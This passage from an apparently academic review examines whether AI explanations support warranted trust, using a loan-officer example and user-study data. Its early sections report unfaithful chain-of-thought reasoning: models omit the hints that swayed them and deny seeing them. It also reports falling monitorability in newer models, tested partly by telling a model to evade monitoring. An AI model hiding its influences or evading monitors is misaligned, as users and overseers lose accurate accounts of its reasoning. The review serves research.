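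As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such cues systematically changed models' answers, though the models' reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a longer explanation is not necessarily a more candid one.

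These figures are for two models that are now old. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they were already better than the figures for models without such training. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was lowest for one kind, at 35.5%, and was 53.9% for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people.

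Small differences in these rates mean little. In related work, Young classified the texts from the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The difference between the chain of thought and the final answer is much larger. By a keyword count, hints were acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. This measure is crude, since a text can mention a hint without relying on it, but the gap suggests that a loan officer who sees only the final answer and its short justification will miss most of what the chain of thought would have told her.

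### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text leaves out most of what a network computed, and that may include the hint. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the answers influenced by the hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then ran other tests on the same cases, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, which means that in those cases the text had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

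They also had each model answer the same question many times. If *n* attempts follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For one model and the professor's hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting or hidden in metadata, so the defence covers only some kinds of influence.

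It also does little to reassure a user, who normally reads one explanation. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, a 0.9 chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts means that 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.9, so *p* is about 0.13. The officer would learn about the manager's note roughly one time in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission doesn't make the rest of the text false. But if the note changed the verdict, she needed to know about it, and an explanation without it misleads her almost as badly as a false one.

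Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer may produce a worse account than the chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting sentences into models' reasoning reliably changed their outputs, so the reasoning text did influence the answers. Yet when the researchers asked for an explanation, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning. For the more extreme insertions, the disclosure rates were 1.0% for Qwen3-8B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.9% for Qwen3-235B. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint in a question while giving the hinted answer.

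The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict what that model will do on related inputs. For every model tested, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion. An officer who could predict the model's verdicts 70% of the time would reach 80% if explanations corrected a third of her errors. This useful gain is compatible with the hint results, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria correctly and omit an unusual influence on one verdict.

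### The newest models

A chain of thought has to contain the model's reasoning only if the model cannot reach the answer without writing that reasoning down. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure what models can do when they must answer immediately. They report how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This figure has doubled about every year for six years and exceeded three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median forecast is more than seven minutes by 2028, with considerable uncertainty. If a model can decide a routine loan application immediately, the explanation it then writes may only justify a decision it has already made.

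In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. It differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought that misdescribes some of the reasoning may still reveal misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when monitors could see the full context. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete many more tasks with no chain of thought, and that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

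OpenAI adds in its safety overview that the concern rests largely on tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring. It reports no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The findings therefore don't show that Astra's reasoning usually misleads its readers. But OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

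Other developers report mixed trends. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning text remained legible and informative. Anthropic's tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models, but less in the more powerful ones. Developers measure monitorability and faithfulness differently, and Davies and Bearman found none that publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set would have to cover justifications written after the fact, text that the model needs for its computation but whose words don't describe that computation, and information concealed in the choice of words. No single test detects all three.

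### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

Using readable models for high-stakes decisions, as Rudin proposes, would avoid the problem. If the bank's model adds up ten weighted facts about a borrower, the loan officer can redo the sum and get the same score. She doesn't have to choose between LIME and KernelSHAP or check whether either is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that developers have to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable." Many researchers treated attention, a mechanism language models use to weight the words in a text, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. This is a good warning about opaque models with one readable part, but it applies much less to a sum that the officer can redo. She still has to interpret the sum's weights carefully, for the reasons Lipton gave.

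The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues write that deep neural networks often predict better. Rudin replies that the difference is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. FICO's use of logistic regression suggests that a readable model can also be good enough for commercial credit scoring. Simpler models can be expected to do about as well where outcomes depend heavily on events that are not on file, such as a later illness or divorce, because added complexity can do little to improve the prediction.

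Success on particular tasks doesn't establish a general rule, so the bank would need figures for its own applicants. If a readable model classifies 79% of them correctly and an opaque one 80%, choosing the readable one means 100 more errors in every 10,000 applications. The bank might accept those errors to have reasons it can defend to applicants and auditors. The choice also depends on whether people catch more mistakes when they can read a model, and finding that out requires experiments with users.

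There is usually no readable model that works comparably well on photographs, scans or free text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a person couldn't interpret its weight, and the language models that answer open questions have billions of weights. Developers can sometimes limit the opaque part to a step that people can check. For example, a language model could extract an applicant's income and debts from bank statements, a loan officer could check these figures against the statements, and a readable model could then compute the applicant's credit score.

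### Inspecting a model's internals

Experts can examine the computation of models that nobody can read directly. Zaman and Srivastava studied a model whose written chain of thought never mentioned a hint it had been given. They used the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate states into words, to follow ideas connected with the hint through the model's layers. They also used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the chain of thought. Some of the effect passed through it even when the text omitted the hint, because the hint changed the argument the model wrote, and that argument changed the answer.

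Experts can thus detect an influence that the explanation leaves out, at least when they planted it themselves. Finding an influence that nobody suspects is harder. Detection also requires access to the model's internal states, which a bank that rents a model from a vendor may not have. A loan officer would get the result second-hand, perhaps from the vendor's documentation, and would have to trust both the experts and the vendor.

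### How faithful an explanation must be

Warranted trust must change when the system's trustworthiness changes. An explanation is therefore faithful enough for a given contract if it reliably changes when the model's reasoning goes wrong in a way that would break that contract, even if it leaves out much else.

The measured rates show how much the degree of faithfulness matters. Suppose the manager's note improperly changes 10% of the model's verdicts. The chain of thought reports this influence in a share *r* of those cases and never reports it falsely. When the officer reads an explanation with no sign of the note, the probability that the note changed the verdict is

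0.1 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.1r)

At the 25% rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only from 10% to 7.7%. At 89.9%, the highest rate in Young's study, it falls to 1.1%. An officer would be wrong to relax after reading a clean explanation in the first case, but would have a fairly good reason to in the second.

The officer can't assume that either figure applies to her bank's model, because both come from exam questions with artificial hints. The bank, or someone it trusts, would have to plant the faults it fears in its own model and applications, then count how often the explanations reveal those faults and how often they report ones that aren't there. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. The officer would also need enough expertise to recognise when a reported influence is improper.

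Such a test gives an explanation method a track record, just as accuracy tests do for a model. The officer's intrinsic trust in an opaque model therefore depends on her extrinsic trust in the method that explains it, whereas she can check a readable model by redoing the calculation herself.

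## Do explanations of predictions help people reject wrong ones?

A faithful explanation may not help a loan officer tell a model's right outputs from its wrong ones. Some researchers study whether explanations help by asking people how much they trust a system, and others by recording what people do when the system gives them wrong advice. The two methods often lead to different conclusions.

### What questionnaires record

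Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust, published between 2017 and 2024, and found an average correlation of 0.196. Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). They call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. Based on the spread they report, the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4.

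Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, which typically ask people to rate statements about the system on a scale. These ratings measure how much people trust the system, but not whether it deserves their trust. Suppose half the participants in an experiment use a good model and half use a poor one, and both groups rate their trust at 3 out of 5 without explanations. If explanations raise both ratings to 3.5, explainability correlates with trust, even though people trust the poor model as much as the good one. If explanations instead raise trust in the good model to 4 and lower trust in the poor one to 2, they have done what Jacovi and colleagues ask of them, but the average is still 3, so the correlation is zero. Neither a positive correlation nor a correlation of zero therefore shows whether explanations produce warranted trust.

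Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what people do. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI's advice, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. People who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If low trust makes people check, a designer who raises trust ratings may end up with users who check less.

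Behaviour can also change a good deal while ratings of trust barely change. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's advice. Those who saw no explanations agreed with the AI in 74% of their final decisions, compared with 85% to 89% for those who saw explanations. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how reliable they rated the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Explanations mainly affected ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI was.

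### Switching and holding firm

To find out whether people reject wrong advice, researchers have to know what they would have answered without it. Most experiments therefore have two steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 for experiments of this kind:

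switching rate = (times the person switched to the AI's right answer) / (times only the AI was right)

holding rate = (times the person kept her right answer) / (times only the person was right)

Schemmer and colleagues call the first relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. An officer who accepts a right answer she had already given hasn't shown that she can tell good advice from bad. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older approach that counts these cases, so a person who often happens to agree with a good AI looks like a careful judge of its advice.

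A hypothetical set of 100 loan applications shows why researchers need both rates. The model is right about 70 of them, and a loan officer working alone is right about 50.

| Who is right at first | Applications | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Only the officer | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
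| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 69 |

With explanations, the officer's switching rate rises from 75% to 87.5% and her accuracy from 68% to 69%. But her holding rate halves, from 40% to 20%, so she now gives up 16 of the 20 right answers that the model contradicts, instead of 12. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this loss and report a small improvement. The bank would do slightly better if it let the model decide alone, while an officer who could always tell who was right would reach 90%.

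The explanations didn't make her better at telling right advice from wrong. Without them, she switched to the model's answer in 75% of the cases where only the model was right and in 60% of the cases where only she was right, a difference of 15 points. With them, the figures were 87.5% and 80%, a difference of 7.5 points. Her accuracy rose only because she deferred more often to a model that is right more often than she is.

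With a weaker model, the same change would do harm. The effect on accuracy is the change in each rate multiplied by the share of cases it applies to:

0.40 × 0.125 − 0.20 × 0.20 = +0.01

If the officer were the stronger of the two, so that only the model was right in 20 cases and only she was right in 40, the sum would be

0.20 × 0.125 − 0.40 × 0.20 = −0.055

Her accuracy would fall by 5.5 points even though the explanations affected her in the same way. Two experiments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether explanations help just because one used a better AI.

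### Bad judgement and bad luck

Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on AI by how each case turned out, which they call outcome-graded reliance. Suppose two borrowers submit identical applications, the AI recommends approving both, and a loan officer follows its advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the officer was right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, although she couldn't have known of any difference between them. A person who is right 60% of the time would also be at fault for following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time whenever the AI turned out to be wrong.

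Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately if she follows whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she knows. She may know only how often each has been right in the past. She may also know which kinds of case the AI often gets wrong, as experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure often fails in snow. Or she may know that the AI errs mostly by refusing when it should approve, in which case she can accept its approvals and examine its refusals. Fok and Weld think an explanation rarely adds to this knowledge unless it lets her verify the answer.

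They also point out that good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. In their image-sorting example, Avery and Blake both rely on the AI almost perfectly when reliance is graded by outcomes, yet Avery is far more accurate than Blake.

The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about the 100 loan applications. If the officer knows only that the model is right 70% of the time and she is right 50%, her best strategy is to follow it whenever they disagree. Her holding rate would then be zero, so a fall from 40% to 20% is an improvement. If she has some way of recognising the 20 cases in which only she is right, the same fall is a change for the worse.

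Researchers can tell which of these is true by looking at outcomes across many cases. If the officers have no information that distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones, they will switch to both equally often, apart from chance. Explanations can then change how often they defer, but can't create a difference between the two rates. If explanations do increase that difference, they have probably given people information they could use. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers report overall performance instead of appropriate reliance, but that measure alone would miss what happened in the loan example. Researchers also need to report both switching rates and the AI's accuracy on its own.

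### Experiments with explained predictions

All of these figures come from an experiment by He and colleagues, which used a task much like the loan officer's. Participants read 11 facts about an applicant, decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, saw the AI's advice and decided again. They did this for ten applicants, and the AI was right about seven of them. One group saw no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature importance, the smallest change that would reverse the result, and a tool for trying out altered applications. Two more groups got the same explanations from a menu-based chatbot, and for one of these groups the chatbot also compared the participant's reasons with the AI's. A fifth group could question a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

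| Explanations | Accuracy | Switching rate | Holding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot that discussed the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every form of explanation significantly lowered the holding rate. The switching rate rose in every group, but the increase was significant only for the first menu chatbot. The differences in accuracy were small and could be due to chance, and no group's average reached the 70% that the AI achieved alone. The pattern closely resembles the invented example, except that resistance to wrong advice fell more steeply.

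The GPT-4 chatbot had the worst effect on resistance to wrong advice, even though participants could ask it anything and spent the most time on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for those with no explanations. When participants named the three facts that had mattered most to their decisions, this group's choices matched the model's ranking less well than those of the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. Consistent with this, participants who reported understanding more accepted wrong advice more often. But the experiment didn't test this cause against simpler ones, such as longer, more fluent arguments being more persuasive. The rates at which people kept their correct answers also rest on little data per person, because each participant received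 wrong advice only three times and was not always right to begin with.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some participants saw only the AI's advice. Others also saw feature importance, shown as coloured highlights on the table of facts, a bar chart or a written paragraph. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the advice and 72.3% afterwards, while the AI was right about 73% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some degree.

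The explanations' contribution to this depended on their form and on the reader's experience with AI. Participants with no AI experience who read the written paragraphs switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong, so the paragraphs persuaded them but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Experienced participants who saw the bar charts did worse than chance, switching in 53.0% of the cases where the AI was right and 59.0% of those where it was wrong. The paragraphs and charts presented the same facts about feature importance, yet their effects differed considerably. Spillner and colleagues had planned to test other questions and made these comparisons afterwards, without significance tests, so the figures for small groups may not hold up.

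*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), found a milder version of the pattern. In it, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these rates would imply that people's accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, still well below the AI's.

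The small drop in overriding, from 40.0% to 37.7%, could be due to chance or a real effect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), detecting a drop of that size would take about 7,000 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group. It is clearer that explanations did not greatly improve people's ability to catch errors.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them conflict made no difference. Outside such an experiment, agreement between two sources is usually some evidence that both are right, so it was reasonable for participants to be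 swayed by it. Their lack of response to conflict is worrying, because a warning of that kind is one of the main things a user might hope to get from an explanation.

Explanations by example seem to have the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown similar past cases had a higher switching rate than people shown feature importance, but a lower holding rate than people shown no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in the holding rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

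Mishra and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues used their two rates to test feature-importance explanations, and found that people adopted more correct advice without becoming less likely to override wrong advice. That helps people who tend to reject good advice. But Mishra and colleagues also cite several experiments, including those of Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations led people to accept the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong. None of the experiments described here found that explanations of predictions made people clearly better at rejecting wrong advice.

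Readable models show people the actual calculation instead of an approximation, but this may not help them reject wrong predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this with predictions of apartment prices. Fok and Weld cite this study as one of two in which whether a model was readable in itself or explained afterwards made no significant difference to people's decisions. They also list it among the results without complementary performance. So the loan officer may be able to redo a readable model's sum and still not notice when its answer is wrong. Readable models still have advantages for auditors and applicants, which don't depend on the officer catching single errors.

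### Averages over many experiments

Meta-analyses agree with this picture on accuracy. Mishra and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments covered many kinds of AI assistance, so the result can't be attributed to explanations. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that isolates the effect of explanations. It found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations brought no further gain.

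Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is zero. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the holding rate fell by half or more, but accuracy hardly changed because the extra errors people accepted roughly cancelled out the extra corrections. In medicine or lending, one kind of change may matter much more than the other. If accepting a wrong refusal means an applicant loses her home, while rejecting a correct one loses the bank a little money, a fall in the holding rate is serious even when accuracy stays the same.

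Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, and 22 of 729 results met their criteria. They count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. These counts do not show how often explanations succeed, because they cover everything researchers tried or varied. The positive group consists largely of methods that make people think harder or consult a second opinion, together with one style of explanation that sets out a logical deduction. The negative group includes difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, neither of which is meant to improve judgement. Feature-importance explanations and explanations by example, the two kinds researchers study most often, both appear under "no effect".

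Even these labels are rough. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions as helpful, but Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. A study can also show no effect on appropriate reliance because its explanations changed nothing, because it had too few participants to detect a change, or because people switched more but held firm less. Counting studies can't separate these possibilities. Pooling the two rates across studies could, but it would be hard because the studies define and report reliance in so many different ways.

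### What the experiments can't show

Many researchers test explanations on proxy tasks, such as asking participants to guess what the AI will output instead of deciding the case themselves. Buçinca and colleagues compared proxy tasks with real decisions in 2020. Spillner and colleagues report that results on the proxy tasks didn't predict results on real decisions, and that people's opinions of the explanations didn't predict how well they performed. An explanation that helps a loan officer predict the model's output may therefore not help the officer predict whether a borrower will repay.

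A second problem is that 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such participants may lack the expectations about good reasoning that intrinsic trust requires. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against giving explanations to the general public as a safeguard against errors, but much weaker evidence about professionals. Professionals might not do better, though, because their confident expectations may lead them to accept a plausible explanation of a wrong answer.

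In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), people with more to lose followed an AI's wrong advice more often. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures. One group was told that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other was told that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 unless they met a stricter standard. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide but was no more accurate, and both groups gave the AI the same median trust rating. The study was small, the AI's advice came without explanations, and losing £4.50 is far less serious than harming a patient. Still, the result weakens the objection that participants in the other experiments would have been careful if they had had more to lose.

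Participants may also barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it missed it. The instruction always appeared when the AI agreed with the participant, and people generally took about half as long over their final answer in those cases as when it disagreed. They may have read more closely when the AI disagreed with them. But if people read little of an explanation, an experiment measures the effect of displaying it more than the effect of its content. Whether users can be persuaded to check more carefully is a separate question from whether the explanation would help them if they did.

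Some of these experiments also simulated the AI, including seven of the 22 studies in the review. In the part of Spillner and colleagues' study that used highlights, the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and then worked out which facts best fitted each one. These highlights supported the answer even when it was wrong, so they had little chance of exposing a mistake. A real model's explanations might occasionally reveal a mistake, as the snow did in the wolf and husky experiment.

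The two-step procedure used to measure switching and holding rates may alter behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it. The loan officer normally sees the model's score along with the application, before she has formed a view, so she may be easier to sway than someone who has just committed to an answer. The holding rates from these experiments could therefore be too optimistic for her.

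Most experiments also end before participants can learn from experience. Spillner and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants whether their decisions were right. A loan officer who used the same model for years and found out which borrowers defaulted might notice that its explanations look different when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, so it remains unclear whether explanations would help people learn a model's weaknesses.

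According to Mishra and colleagues, researchers still rarely evaluate explainable AI with people, and for systems that combine several kinds of data, they mostly judge explanation methods by their faithfulness. A developer who chooses a method from the technical literature will often find no evidence of how it affects users' decisions.

Nearly all research on appropriate reliance also uses tasks with a fixed right answer, where people can only accept or reject the AI's answer. A language model's written answer may be partly right and partly wrong, and the user may keep some sentences and rewrite others. It is unclear what the switching and holding rates mean for such an answer until someone divides it into separate claims and determines which are true.

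## What helps people check answers written by language models?

Language models usually justify their answers even when nobody asks them to. If someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, it adds a paragraph of population figures. The paragraph is fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, because developers train these models partly on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The paragraph may also contain errors, such as a false figure supporting a true answer, so the user has more to check.

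The explanation a language model gives for its answer is an argument that the answer is right, and it may not describe how the model reached it. Users often miss this difference. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine believed its explanations described at least partly accurately how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. Users who understand the difference still have to decide whether the answer is correct.

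### Fluency and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability, normally hidden from users, that the model had assigned to its answer.

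One measure of how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people's estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

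In a second experiment, with 179 other people, longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgment. The longest explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and their readers scored 0.54. Readers who saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" scored 0.57, which is not a meaningful difference. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had little except the wording to judge by. A physicist reading a bad explanation of a physics answer might do much better.

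### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effects of explanations from those of sources. They gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions each and showed them answers from an imaginary language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations, and the sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

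| The answer came with | People who accepted it when it was right | People who accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The improvement was modest, though, since people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

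People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. With sources, the scores were 5.99 and 5.44, so people became somewhat better at noticing that a wrong answer had poor support.

As in the earlier loan example, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If people reacted the same way to other models, the explanation would improve their accuracy only when the model was right more than about 57% of the time. If the model was right 90% of the time, people would be more accurate overall but would also accept more of its wrong answers. That may be acceptable for trivia, but probably not when one wrong answer can do serious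 harm.

Part of the benefit came from people who read the sources. Participants opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where they could. When the model's answer was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't open one and 19.5% when there were no sources to open. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and might have done better anyway. The low accuracy even among those who clicked suggests that finding the relevant fact on a web page is hard, or that some people opened a page without looking for it.

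These sources were also unusually good. All of them existed, and they tended to be accurate even when the answer was wrong, so readers could often find the mistake. A model that cites invented sources or pages that repeat its error would help people much less and might make a wrong answer look better supported.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil about 213 million people and South America about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. A program that marked such contradictions might help more than leaving readers to find them.

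### Reading the document, a passage or a justification

Sources are more useful if people can find the relevant part quickly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers against a document. A language model had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals. The 162 participants each marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect, and on average 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

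One group had the full article. Another had only three paragraphs, which a search program had selected because they shared the most relevant words with the answer. The last group had only an explanation from a language model. The final column of the table is calculated from the averages that Irons and colleagues report.

| Participants had | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
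|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| An explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The calculation works because accuracy counts the right answers people accepted and the wrong answers they rejected, while acceptance counts the right answers and the wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy leaves the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is therefore

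0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3)

The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with explanations caught far fewer errors. They made up for this by accepting about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for people with the article and 84% for people with passages. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been about 95% accurate and the passage group about 84%. A company that measured only speed and accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people who read them missed most of the errors.

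The experiment's design helps explain this large effect. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check, and they had no article to check the answer against. An explanation that gave the evidence for and against an answer might have done less harm.

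Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, the three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that drew together several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with passages tended to reject too many of these complex answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain everything the answer drew on. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that passages work well for checking facts that appear in one place, while checking summaries may require the whole document.

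Explanations did no clear harm in a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which also forms part of Sun's thesis. The experiment showed 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and participants could click to reveal two documents on the same page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and a third saw neither.

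| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

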